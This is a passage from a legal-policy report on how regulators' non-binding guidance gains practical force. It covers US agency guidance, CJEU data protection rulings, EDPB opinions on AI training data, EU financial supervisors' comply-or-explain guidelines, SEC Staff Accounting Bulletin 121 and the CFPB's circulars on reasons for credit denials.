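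Smaller firms get the same result by buying services. Many doctors leave their billing to specialist companies that know Medicare's guidance in detail and follow it. Small sellers of household appliances use commercial laboratories that do the same with energy efficiency guidance. These doctors and sellers may never read the guidance themselves, and would have to tell their supplier to do something unusual to depart from it.

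A contract can make guidance legally binding between the parties. If a hospital requires its software supplier to follow a regulator's guideline, the supplier breaches the contract by departing from the guideline, even if a court would find that the guideline misreads the statute. The EPA often makes compliance with its guidance a condition of settling a case, so a company that settles agrees to a duty that the guidance alone could not impose. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging more to cover companies that depart from a guideline, and auditors could add to it by using the guideline as a checklist.

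Legal advisers have reasons to be cautious too. A lawyer who recommends departing from guidance may be blamed for an investigation, whereas recommending that the client follow it may only cost the client some money. Legal advice can also blur the difference between guidance and law. One law firm, for example, presented New York City's FAQ on hiring tools as a statement of where the law applied. Companies that depart from guidance may also face private lawsuits. According to a former FDA lawyer, consumers have sued food companies on the basis of FDA warning letters that relied on guidance.

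### When the law holds a regulator to its own guidance

In the heating-pipe case, *Dansk Rørindustri*, the pipe makers objected that the Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines it adopted after the cartel had begun. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes such guidelines and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them, it may breach general principles of EU law such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations (those that an authority has given people good reason to hold). In *JCB Service*, a later judgment that Competition Policy International quotes, the Court called the guidelines "rules of practice" and said the Commission may depart from them in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment.

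This protects a company that follows the guidelines, but it also makes them more rigid. An official who grants one company an exception must be able to explain why its competitors do not deserve one too. It is safer for the official to apply the guidelines as written, and companies that expect this will plan accordingly.

Companies can hold the Commission to the fining guidelines in force, but they cannot legitimately expect it to keep fines at their past level or to keep calculating them in the same way. The Court accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment covers fining guidelines, but it ruled against the pipe makers because they could reasonably have foreseen a stricter method. The judgment also concerns fines, over which the Commission has a wide discretion that it lacks over the meaning of a statute.

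In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a US federal appeals court struck down FDA guidance on food contaminants because the agency had bound itself, without notice and comment, not to act against contamination below certain levels. Parrillo writes that agencies responded to such rulings mostly by adding stronger disclaimers to their guidance.

### National courts' duty to consider recommendations

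Guidance can also affect how a court reads the law. The leading EU case is the European Court of Justice's *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989). A Brussels labour tribunal hearing Grimaldi's dispute with Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund asked what effect two Commission recommendations from the 1960s had, including one on a European list of occupational diseases. The Court held that recommendations create no rights that individuals can rely on before a national court, but that national courts must take them into consideration, particularly when they help to interpret national measures that implement them or when they are meant to supplement binding EU law.

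A party can therefore cite a recommendation and expect the judge to address it. A judge with no settled view of an unclear provision may well adopt the Commission's reading. In the worked example, if this raised the regulator's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the expected fine would rise from €15 million to €18 million. The case concerned formal recommendations, which the EU treaties list as a type of legal act. It therefore supports the same duty for guidelines only by analogy, and barely supports it for FAQs.

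In the United States, judges' deference to agencies seems to be a weak reason for companies to follow guidance. Only four of Parrillo's interviewees mentioned it, although scores of them discussed why companies follow guidance. Most disputes end long before a court reviews them. The later *Loper Bright* decision has therefore probably changed companies' behaviour less than it changed legal doctrine.

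### Whether officials intend to coerce

In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony argued that agencies often deliberately use guidance to impose rules without notice and comment. Parrillo agrees that companies often have to follow guidance in practice, but found that this is normally not because officials intended it. Guidance gets its force from the licences, inspections and penalties that Congress created, which would have the same effect whatever officials intended.

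Agencies can also be inflexible without acting in bad faith. A company that wins an exception gains an advantage over its competitors, who complain or ask for the same treatment. Each request takes staff time to assess, and senior officials dislike overruling the staff they depend on. Parrillo suggests that agencies publish their reasons for each exception and apply them to similar cases, though this too takes money and staff.

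The interviews contain some exceptions. Staff who helped write a guideline sometimes felt they owned it. After the FDA adopted a rule on drug labelling in 2006, it quickly issued about 20 guidance documents, which many in the industry saw as a way around the rule the White House had approved. Parrillo considers inflexibility most troubling when officials refuse to reconsider guidance simply because they believe it is right, since in that case they should make a binding rule.

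Parrillo's sample may have favoured a charitable view of officials, because most of the interviewees outside government had once worked for an agency, but the largest group was people in industry, who had good reason to complain. Parrillo also accepts that senior officials usually know companies will follow the guidance they publish. An official can therefore choose guidance over a rule because it is quicker and works nearly as well, without intending to coerce anyone, but a company that spends €8 million following a doubtful interpretation bears that cost whatever the official intended.

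### When companies ignore guidance

Most employers largely ignore guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). John Newquist, who worked there for 29 years, told Parrillo that the average construction company or manufacturer follows it "not at all". OSHA approves nothing in advance, and it has so few inspectors that the average time between visits to an employer is estimated at 70 to 140 years. Fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. If OSHA visited once a century, an employer certain to be fined $5,000 would face an expected fine of $50 a year. Very large companies do follow the guidance, since they have safety departments and more sites to inspect. Mine operators, whose mines are inspected four times a year by a separate agency, also receive guidance regularly and treat it as a normal part of business.

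Differences between agencies could explain some of this, so comparisons within a single agency are more informative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises about 150 large banks and similar institutions, and more than 15,000 other firms such as payday lenders and debt collectors. Banks generally read and act on its guidance. Many of the other firms need no federal approval to expand, rarely or never see an examiner, and hope that the agency will not find them. A similar split exists under the Clean Water Act, where the same guidance applies to landowners who ask whether they need a permit and to those who build without asking. An environmental lawyer told Parrillo that guidance might work almost as well as a binding rule for landowners who ask, but that the lack of a rule made a real difference for those who do not.

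A regulator with only guidance has to prove in each case that the company broke the statute. The Federal Trade Commission sued about 25 debt-settlement firms one by one, but many other scams continued, according to David Vladeck, who ran its consumer protection bureau. The scammers stopped only after the agency adopted a binding rule that defined the illegal conduct and made cases quick to win. Whether a regulator's policy is binding therefore matters most for companies that are prepared to be sued or don't expect to be caught.

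New York City's law on hiring tools resembles workplace safety regulation in this respect. The city does not approve tools in advance and has relied on complaints to find violations, so an employer that stays quiet has had little to fear from the statute, let alone from the FAQ. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models are more like large banks. They are few and easy to find, deal repeatedly with the same office of the Commission, and have staff to read whatever it publishes.

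## Data protection guidance tested against court rulings

Companies usually follow guidance, so judges seldom get to compare it with the statute. Such comparisons are more common in data protection than in most fields because authorities began publishing guidance on the GDPR before it applied, anyone can complain to an authority, and national courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what a provision means. In three judgments, the CJEU has decided questions on which authorities had already taken a position in guidance.

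### Commercial interests in the Netherlands

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets an organisation use personal data without consent if the use is "necessary for the purposes of the legitimate interests" of that organisation or someone else. This does not apply if the interests or rights of the people concerned override those interests. The GDPR does not define a legitimate interest, but recital 47 gives direct marketing as a possible example.

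In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published guidance saying that purely commercial interests could not count as legitimate interests under the GDPR, according to HSF Kramer's *CJEU Commercial interest may be considered necessary for controller's legitimate interest*. The AP argued that an interest counts only if the law recognises it as worth protecting. A company that wanted to use personal data only to make money therefore needed another legal basis, usually consent, however little the use affected anyone. Privacy World's *Article 29 Working Party/EDPB* reports that the European Commission objected that this reading was "not in line with the GDPR", the EU authorities' joint guidelines or the case law. Dutch companies therefore had conflicting guidance, and the stricter version came from the AP, which could fine them.

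In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined VoetbalTV, a company that filmed amateur football matches and showed them in an app, €575,000. A court in Utrecht annulled the fine that November and rejected the AP's reading that a purely commercial interest cannot be a legitimate interest under the GDPR. In July 2022, after VoetbalTV had gone bankrupt, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, also ruled for the company, but on a narrower ground. It found that VoetbalTV's interests were not purely commercial, because the company also wanted to let fans watch matches and trainers analyse them. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the AP's reading was correct, and the guidance remained in place.

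Another case settled the question. In June 2018 the Royal Dutch Lawn Tennis Association (KNLTB) sold its members' data to two sponsors. A sports retailer received names and addresses for a leaflet. A lottery and casino company also received birth dates, telephone numbers and email addresses for a telephone campaign. The AP fined the association €525,000 in December 2019, although the sale was the year before the guidance appeared. The association sued, and the Amsterdam court referred the question to the CJEU.

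In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), the CJEU rejected the Dutch data protection authority's view that a legitimate interest must be provided for by law. The court held that a wide range of interests can be legitimate and that the legislature had set no such requirement, so the interest only has to be lawful. It considered this "particularly true" because recital 47 mentions direct marketing.

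The CJEU did not clear the tennis association. The sale also had to be strictly necessary, and the court noted that the association could have asked its members first. It told the Amsterdam court to consider whether members could have expected the sale when they joined a tennis club, and whether calls from a gambling company might expose some of them to addiction. The fine could therefore be justified even though the guidance behind it was wrong. The AP had ruled out a whole class of interests in advance, although the GDPR requires authorities to weigh them case by case. This added most to the duties of companies whose commercial use of data was harmless enough to pass that test.

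FEDMA's *CJEU*, a statement by the European direct marketing association, welcomed the judgment as the end of "five years of uncertainty". Four days after the judgment, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) repeats the draft's test that an interest must be lawful, clearly articulated and real. The test does not exclude commercial interests.

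### Coded data and *EDPS v SRB*

Organisations often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. Article 4(1) defines personal data as information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Under recital 26, a person is identifiable if the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or someone else is reasonably likely to use available means to identify them. The legal dispute is whether coded data are personal when held by a recipient who does not have the key. The data stay personal on an absolute reading, because the sender can still identify people, while on a relative reading the answer depends on whether the recipient can.

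The EDPB leaned towards the absolute reading in January 2025. In its consultation draft, *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), the Board wrote that coded data remain personal even if different people hold the data and the key, provided the two could be combined by means reasonably likely to be used by "the controller or by another person". A controller that keeps the key nearly always has such means, so the condition excluded little. The Board omitted the condition from its short summary, *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025).

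The CJEU was already considering the question when the EDPB published this draft. According to eucrim's *Case C-413/23 P*, the EDPB was supporting one of the parties, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), while the European Commission supported the other. Three weeks after the draft was published, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, published an opinion favouring the relative reading. Google (2025) told the EDPB that this opinion "directly contradicts" its view.

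The case began with the 2017 rescue of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in coded form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The EDPS agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision in 2023. The dispute fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

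In September 2025 the CJEU accepted the relative reading, under which coded data are not personal "in all cases and for every person" (press release, the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025)). But the EDPS won the appeal on the other two issues. The comments were personal opinions, so they related to the people who wrote them without further analysis. The SRB also had to tell those people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB knew who the commenters were at that point. The CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

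Both sides said the ruling supported them. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data* describes it as a rejection of the authorities' "absolute position". The digital rights network EDRi writes in *When data relate to us* that the ruling "reaffirms, not narrows" earlier case law and that pseudonymised data are still personal. Such data are still personal for the organisation that holds the key, but saying they are personal for every recipient contradicts the judgment.

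An example adapted from the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) shows how the relative test works. A hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a research institute.

| Situation | Personal data for the hospital? | Personal data for the institute? |
|---|---|---|
| The institute works independently and has no realistic way to identify patients | Yes | No |
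| The institute could recognise patients by matching the records with news reports about a rare disease | Yes | Yes |
| The institute analyses the records on the hospital's behalf | Yes | Yes, because the hospital's position decides |
| The institute is likely to pass the records to an insurer that could identify patients | Yes | Yes, according to the EDPB |

Under the *SRB* ruling, a hospital must tell patients about the institute in all four situations if, when it collects the records, it already plans to share them.

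### What changed after the ruling

The EDPB adopted the anonymisation guidelines as a draft in July 2026. It now accepts that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. For convenience, companies may instead choose a "simplified approach" that ignores differences between recipients, which the EDPB states "can go beyond the legal standard". The EDPB is unusually open here about asking for more than the statute requires, but customers could still make the option mandatory by writing it into their contracts.

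Other parts of the draft could bring the EDPB back towards its old position. The EDPB lists foreign intelligence agencies, rogue employees and cybercriminals among those whose ability to identify people may matter. The CJEU has held that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it and the risk is therefore insignificant in practice. The EDPB accepts this as a starting point but allows evidence of a concrete risk to rebut it. In its example, a media company shares data with a public authority that cannot identify anyone. Hackers could intercept the data and also break into the company's outdated servers, so the data are not anonymous for them. This argument fits the court's focus on real risks, but a regulator that readily assumed hackers would succeed could treat almost any shared data as personal.

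The pseudonymisation guidelines have changed more slowly. In July 2026, ten months after the judgment, the EDPB still cited the January 2025 consultation version.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed settling the matter by changing the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus proposal, which is separate from the AI amendment adopted in July 2026, would write the relative test into the definition of personal data. It would add that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. In the hospital example, this would reverse the institute's answer in the last row. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, and the Council of the EU then rejected the Commission's approach in a February 2026 document (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*). The law firm SKW Schwarz reported in July that EU talks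 on the proposal's GDPR provisions were still under way.

### Automated decisions and *SCHUFA*

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. This could mean that a company may automate such decisions until someone objects, or that it may not automate them at all unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies, such as explicit consent. The difference matters because people rarely object to a system they don't know about.

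The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, interpreted Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It finalised the guidelines containing this interpretation in February 2018, and the EDPB later endorsed them. In December 2023 the CJEU reached the same conclusion in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), holding that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle.

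The case involved a German whose loan application failed after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender were treated as making the decision, the applicant could get no explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know SCHUFA's method and SCHUFA would not have to disclose it.

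On this point the court required more than the authorities' guidance had. The Working Party had distinguished loan decisions made by an algorithm from those a human makes based on an automated profile, and had treated only the first kind as solely automated. A credit agency that relied on this distinction would have concluded that Article 22 did not apply to it.

The CJEU did not say how much weight a lender must give a score before the lender counts as drawing strongly on it. An EU court could well decide that a 40% weight is enough, although a hiring score with that weight can fall outside New York City's rule.

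### What the GDPR's purpose can justify

Critics say data protection authorities overreach by treating privacy as the GDPR's only aim and adding duties that legislators never adopted. Hogan Lovells' *CJEU clears the air* calls the Dutch authority's reading "too strict and business hampering". Companies' lawyers can be expected to make such complaints, but the European Commission, which proposed the GDPR, also opposed the authorities in both the Dutch dispute and the *SRB* case.

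The authorities reply that the GDPR protects a fundamental right and that a narrow reading would let organisations escape it. In its oral pleading in the *SRB* case, the EDPS (2025) relied on a recital about pseudonymised data and argued that protection must apply as soon as the risk of identification is "not insignificant".

The CJEU shares much of this outlook. In the tennis case it began with the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection and said that courts must interpret the grounds for using data without consent restrictively. It still rejected the AP's reading, because the legislators had not imposed the AP's condition and had named direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest. In *SCHUFA* the court adopted the more protective reading, because the word "decision" was broad enough to include a score. An authority can therefore use the GDPR's purpose to choose between readings that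 the words allow, but not to justify a condition that the text contradicts.

The GDPR's purpose does not always favour the stricter reading. According to Recital 4, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

### AI models and personal data

The CJEU has not yet ruled on the main guidance about AI. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB considered whether a trained model is itself personal data, since models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that a large language model stores no personal data, because it holds only statistical relations between fragments of words.

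The EDPB disagreed and called for a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data from the model or that a user could obtain them through queries, even by accident. If a model fails this test, people could in principle demand that its owner erase their data from it. The EDPB acknowledges in the web-scraping guidelines that developers cannot easily erase such data with current technology.

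The Board's test follows the wording of recital 26, so it is a defensible reading of the definition. *SRB* may still change how the test applies. A model could be personal data for a developer who can extract memorised text, but anonymous for a customer who can only send it questions through a filter.

The EDPB also wrote in the opinion that a company deploying someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The GDPR does not expressly impose this duty. The EDPB derives it from the general principle that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance, and a court might find that the deploying company can meet that principle by doing less.

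### Scraping the web for training data

AI developers collect much of their training data by web scraping, in which software automatically copies pages from public websites. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines cover scraping by private companies for generative AI. Developers cannot realistically ask everyone on the internet for consent, so the Board expects most of them to rely on legitimate interests. Its worked examples show where it draws the line:

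- A developer that collects voice recordings for a voice generator, with no safeguards against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests.
- A developer that uses only content people have clearly made public, excludes copyright-protected works, limits memorisation and lets people exercise their rights will generally pass the balancing test.
- A developer that scrapes 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers may inform people through a notice on its website.
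- A developer that scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people with names and email addresses must inform each of them.

The EDPB's guidance on websites that object to scraping may well extend the GDPR beyond its text. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. The EDPB tells developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, and bases this on data minimisation. That principle, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. But a post does not become less necessary for training because the site's owner objects to scraping. The owner may also object for commercial reasons unrelated to users' privacy.

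The Board argues more persuasively elsewhere in the same guidelines that users who know a site blocks scrapers are less likely to expect an AI developer to collect their posts. Under recital 47, users' reasonable expectations count in the balancing test, so robots.txt would be one factor to weigh, and a developer's strong safeguards could sometimes outweigh it. A flat instruction to exclude the site prevents that weighing.

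The guidelines may also narrow a duty. Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters unless a listed exception applies. Large-scale scraping inevitably collects some of this data. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption, but considers that the reasoning can extend to developers who collect sensitive data unintentionally, provided that they filter sources beforehand, delete what they find and keep the model from revealing the rest.

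National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that the comparison with search engines fails because a search engine can remove a result about a particular person, whereas a developer cannot remove that person's data from a trained model and can only hide it with output filters. The objection is serious because being able to remove results did much to make the court's lenient approach to search engines acceptable. If the CJEU agreed, the EDPB would have allowed developers to process data that the GDPR forbids them to use.

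The same article makes a weaker complaint about copyright. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer excludes protected works. The article treats this exclusion as a condition for passing the balancing test, and objects that data protection authorities have no competence to decide copyright disputes. But the EDPB presents the example as one combination of measures that is generally enough, and does not say that every developer needs all of them. The complaint would be stronger if authorities started using the example as a checklist.

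The Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered some of these questions in May 2025, when it refused in urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. It accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis and did not treat the sensitive data among the posts as an obstacle. The decision is provisional and does not bind other courts. The EDPB took comments on its guidelines until 30 October 2026 and may still change them.

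### Consent or pay

Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be "freely given". In late 2023 Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to either consent to personalised advertising or pay a monthly fee. It relied on a CJEU judgment from that July, in which the court said that users who refuse such use of their data must be offered an "equivalent alternative", "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

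In Opinion 08/2024, the European Data Protection Board wrote that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between consenting to the use of their data for behavioural advertising and paying a fee. It asked platforms to consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data, such as ads matched to a page's topic.

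Critics reply that the judges expressly accepted a fee and mentioned no third option. The EDPB argues that people do not choose freely if they cannot afford the fee, or if leaving the platform would cut them off from friends and work. The words "if necessary" and "appropriate" also suggest that the judges did not mean to approve every fee. Meta offered no paid version at the time of that judgment, so the CJEU did not have to decide whether a choice between consent and payment is enough. The judgment therefore leaves room for the EDPB's reading, but that reading goes beyond what the CJEU has held. Meta tried to have the opinion annulled, and the General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the EDPB was right.

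### A tally of the cases

| Question | Guidance | CJEU ruling | Guidance compared with the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a purely commercial interest be legitimate? | No (Dutch authority) | Yes, if it is lawful | Asked for more |
| Are coded data personal for a recipient without the key? | Yes, in nearly all cases (EDPB) | It depends on the recipient's means | Asked for more |
| Does Article 22 prohibit automated decisions? | Yes, with exceptions (Working Party, EDPB) | Yes, and producing a score can count as a decision | Right on the prohibition, asked for less on scores |
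| When is an AI model anonymous? | When extraction is very unlikely (EDPB) | None | Unknown |
| May developers scrape personal data for AI? | Yes, with safeguards (EDPB draft) | None | Unknown |
| Is a choice between consent and payment enough? | Usually not for large platforms (EDPB) | None | Unknown |

The authorities thus lost on one reading, won the appeal in another case but lost on the general principle, and won the third case. A loss rate of about half can overstate how much data protection guidance is wrong. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle disputes whose outcome they can predict, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly close ones. Suppose an authority publishes 100 readings of a statute and 95 are right. If companies challenge the five wrong readings and five doubtful but correct ones, the authority loses half its cases although only 5% of its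 readings are wrong.

The sample could also make guidance look better than it is. The Dutch cases reached court because the AP imposed large fines on organisations that were willing to contest them. Companies that obeyed the same guidance from 2019 to 2024 appear in no judgment. Guidance that narrows a duty is even less likely to be tested, because the companies that benefit have no reason to sue. *SCHUFA* reached the CJEU only because someone who had been refused a loan complained about a score and then took the data protection authority to court. Someone whose medical history is in an AI model's training data would have to find out that it is there before they could complain.

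## Guidance from financial regulators

Data protection authorities usually look at a company after someone complains, whereas bank supervisors monitor the same banks continuously, under very broadly worded statutes. US agencies may act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, but federal law does not define the phrase, so examiners rely mostly on guidance to determine what a sound bank does.

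*Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal opinion by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks and issues guidance. The Federal Reserve inspects banks on site and monitors them remotely, and it keeps full-time examiners at the largest ones. When examiners think an issue needs guidance, the Federal Reserve publishes a Supervision and Regulation letter, or SR letter. It maintains that these letters are not binding. But the examiners who use them also help set each bank's supervisory rating, and a poor rating can block a merger or a new branch.

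Examiners' findings are confidential, so a bank may not publish its examination report or rating. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether an examiner treated a letter as advice or as a requirement, and a bank that disagrees cannot argue its case in public. According to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026), the agencies plan to restrict how they send and store the most sensitive supervisory information, partly by reviewing it at the bank instead.

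### Comply or explain in the European Union

"Comply or explain" comes from company law. After the Cadbury report of 1992, companies listed in London had to follow a code of good governance or tell their shareholders why they did not. EU legislators adapted the idea in 2010, when they created three European supervisory authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. Article 16 of each authority's founding regulation sets out nearly the same procedure:

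1. The European authority issues a guideline to national supervisors, to financial firms or to both. The guideline needs a basis in the EU financial legislation within the authority's remit. The authority consults the public and weighs costs and benefits where appropriate.
2. Within two months, each national supervisor must state whether it complies or intends to comply. A supervisor that refuses must give its reasons.
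3. The European authority publishes the fact that a supervisor does not comply, and may publish the reasons too.
4. Supervisors and firms must "make every effort" to comply. Firms have to report whether they do so only if the guideline asks for it.

Guidelines are not binding, so a national supervisor may refuse to follow one. But it must respond to the guideline, so it cannot depart from it without saying so.

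The position of firms is less clear. A bank that rejects a guideline because it reads the underlying directive differently has hardly made "every effort" to comply, but the guideline creates no obligation for it to breach. In practice, the national supervisor's answer matters more. Once a supervisor has declared that it complies, it applies the guideline in its own inspections, and banks then face it as a national expectation. The French supervisor did this in 2017 with European guidelines on how banks design retail products, which the French banking federation challenged without success. Article 16 gives the right to explain a departure mainly to the supervisor, whereas a company governance code lets the company itself explain a departure to its shareholders, who may well accept it.

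Article 16b, which legislators inserted in 2019, also lets anyone ask a European authority how to apply financial legislation or a guideline in practice. The authority publishes a non-binding answer. If a question requires interpreting EU law, the authority must pass it to the European Commission and publish the Commission's reply. These answers are the most detailed texts but go through the lightest procedure, since the article requires no public consultation on them and national supervisors do not have to declare whether they follow them.

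Small steps can add up across these layers. Suppose a directive requires banks to have "adequate" controls over their products. Under a guideline, banks should review each product regularly, and an answer on the authority's website defines "regularly" as at least once a year. Each text is a fair reading of the one above it. But a court might find that a bank with a simple savings account, unchanged for a decade, has adequate controls if it reviews the account every three years. A test for drift therefore has to compare the answer with the directive, not the guideline.

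### Customers' crypto-assets on the balance sheet

An American dispute over accounting shows that guidance can have a large effect even when the regulators who issue it deny that it is a rule. Many companies hold crypto-assets for their users, which in practice means keeping the secret cryptographic keys that control the assets. Custodians have traditionally left clients' property off their own balance sheets because the clients own it.

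On 31 March 2022, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, announced a different accounting treatment for crypto-assets. Under the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121* (2022), a company that safeguards crypto-assets "should present a liability on its balance sheet" equal to their full market value and record an asset of the same value. It should also disclose who holds the keys and how much of each significant crypto-asset it safeguards. The staff expected companies that already reported to the SEC to apply the treatment in their first accounts for a period ending after 15 June 2022, backdated to the start of that financial year.

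The two entries cancel out, so a company's net worth stays the same. But the size of a bank's balance sheet matters because supervisors compare its capital with its total assets. If a bank with $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in capital starts to hold $50 billion of customers' bitcoin, its assets rise to $150 billion and its capital ratio falls from 8% to 5.3%. It would need another $4 billion in capital to get back to 8%, although it owns none of the bitcoin. A crypto exchange without capital requirements would only have to publish larger totals.

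The staff gave two serious reasons for the bulletin: thieves can take crypto-assets irreversibly, and courts had not settled whether customers would get their assets back if a custodian went bankrupt. The exchange FTX collapsed eight months after the bulletin, owing its customers billions of dollars. The SEC (2024) also stated that the staff issued the bulletin in direct response to companies that had asked for its view.

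The liability is harder to find in binding law. The securities statutes let the Commission prescribe accounting methods, and the Commission relies on standards from a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Under the board's standard on uncertain losses, a company records a liability only if a loss is probable and the company can estimate it. A custodian that sees a 1% chance of losing the whole $50 billion would record nothing. Its expected loss is $500 million, but the staff asked it in the bulletin to record $50 billion. The staff cited no standard that required this figure and instead justified it by the unusual risks. The bulletin is therefore a clear case of widening, at least for custodians who had no reason to expect a loss.

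The SEC introduced staff accounting bulletins in 1975 so that small accounting firms would learn the staff's views as quickly as large firms, which had more contact with the staff. Each bulletin carries a notice that its contents are not rules of the Commission. Companies follow the bulletins because the same staff review their filings, ask for corrections and can refer a company to the enforcement division.

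In August 2022, Senator Cynthia Lummis asked the GAO whether the bulletin was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress strike them down by a fast procedure. The SEC replied that the bulletin was not an agency statement, because the law forbids the Commission to delegate general rulemaking to its staff. The GAO rejected this in October 2023, in a decision that Lummis placed in the Congressional Record (2023). The GAO found that the staff had published guidance that companies "were nevertheless expected to follow", and that the bulletin encouraged them to change how they worked.

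The Congressional Review Act covers interpretive rules and policy statements, which do not need notice and comment. The GAO could therefore decide that the SEC should have sent the bulletin to Congress without deciding whether the SEC should also have consulted the public. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was unmoved, saying "It's just a staff accounting bulletin," as Ho reports in *Gensler Defends SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin on Crypto*.

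The finding let Congress vote on the bulletin, because Congress treats the publication of such a GAO opinion in its official record as if the agency had submitted the rule (Brannon and Carey, *The Congressional Review Act*, 2024). On 8 May 2024 the House voted 228 to 182 to disapprove the bulletin, and the Senate followed by 60 to 38 a week later. President Biden vetoed the resolution on 31 May, saying it would limit the SEC's ability to respond to future problems. That concern has some basis, because the Act bars an agency from reissuing a disapproved rule in substantially the same form without a new law. In July the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

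SEC staff had issued the guidance without a vote of the Commission, and it remained in effect even though majorities in both chambers of Congress had voted to overturn it. That September the staff wrote that their views "remain unchanged", but they also described some custody arrangements, including one at a bank, where they had not objected to leaving the liability off the balance sheet.

On 23 January 2025, three days after President Trump took office, SEC staff withdrew the bulletin as informally as they had issued it, through *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 122* (2025). Custodians returned to the ordinary standards on uncertain losses and had to restate earlier figures as if the old bulletin had never applied. They still had to disclose significant risks to investors.

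### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant "specific reasons" or explain how to get them. Regulation B, the binding rule under the Act, adds that the reasons must be the principal ones, and that a lender cannot just say the applicant's score was too low. Official interpretations of the rule, which also went through notice and comment, require the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

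Lenders that use machine learning may not know which factors led to a refusal, because a complex model can combine hundreds of pieces of data in ways its developers cannot trace. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that these lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal, and that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving accurate ones.

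This added nothing to the law, because the Act contains no exception for complicated technology, and a lender that cannot identify its reasons cannot state them. The circular's most original point is in a footnote about software that explains a model's decisions afterwards by approximating how the model works. Such software might give a short credit history as the reason when the decision depended mostly on several recent loan applications. The CFPB therefore expected lenders to check that these approximations are accurate, and warned that this may be impossible for some models. Neither the Act nor Regulation B mentions such a check, but a lender that skips it risks sending applicants the wrong reasons, which both texts forbid.

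The CFPB (2024) went into more detail in Circular 2023-03, which it released in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register the following April. According to the circular, lenders may rely on the checklist of common reasons in the Bureau's sample forms only if a listed reason is the true one. This too was already in the official texts, which warn that a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor".

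The circular's examples are more debatable. The CFPB considered that if a model refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a specific enough reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would likely have to name details such as the type of shop.

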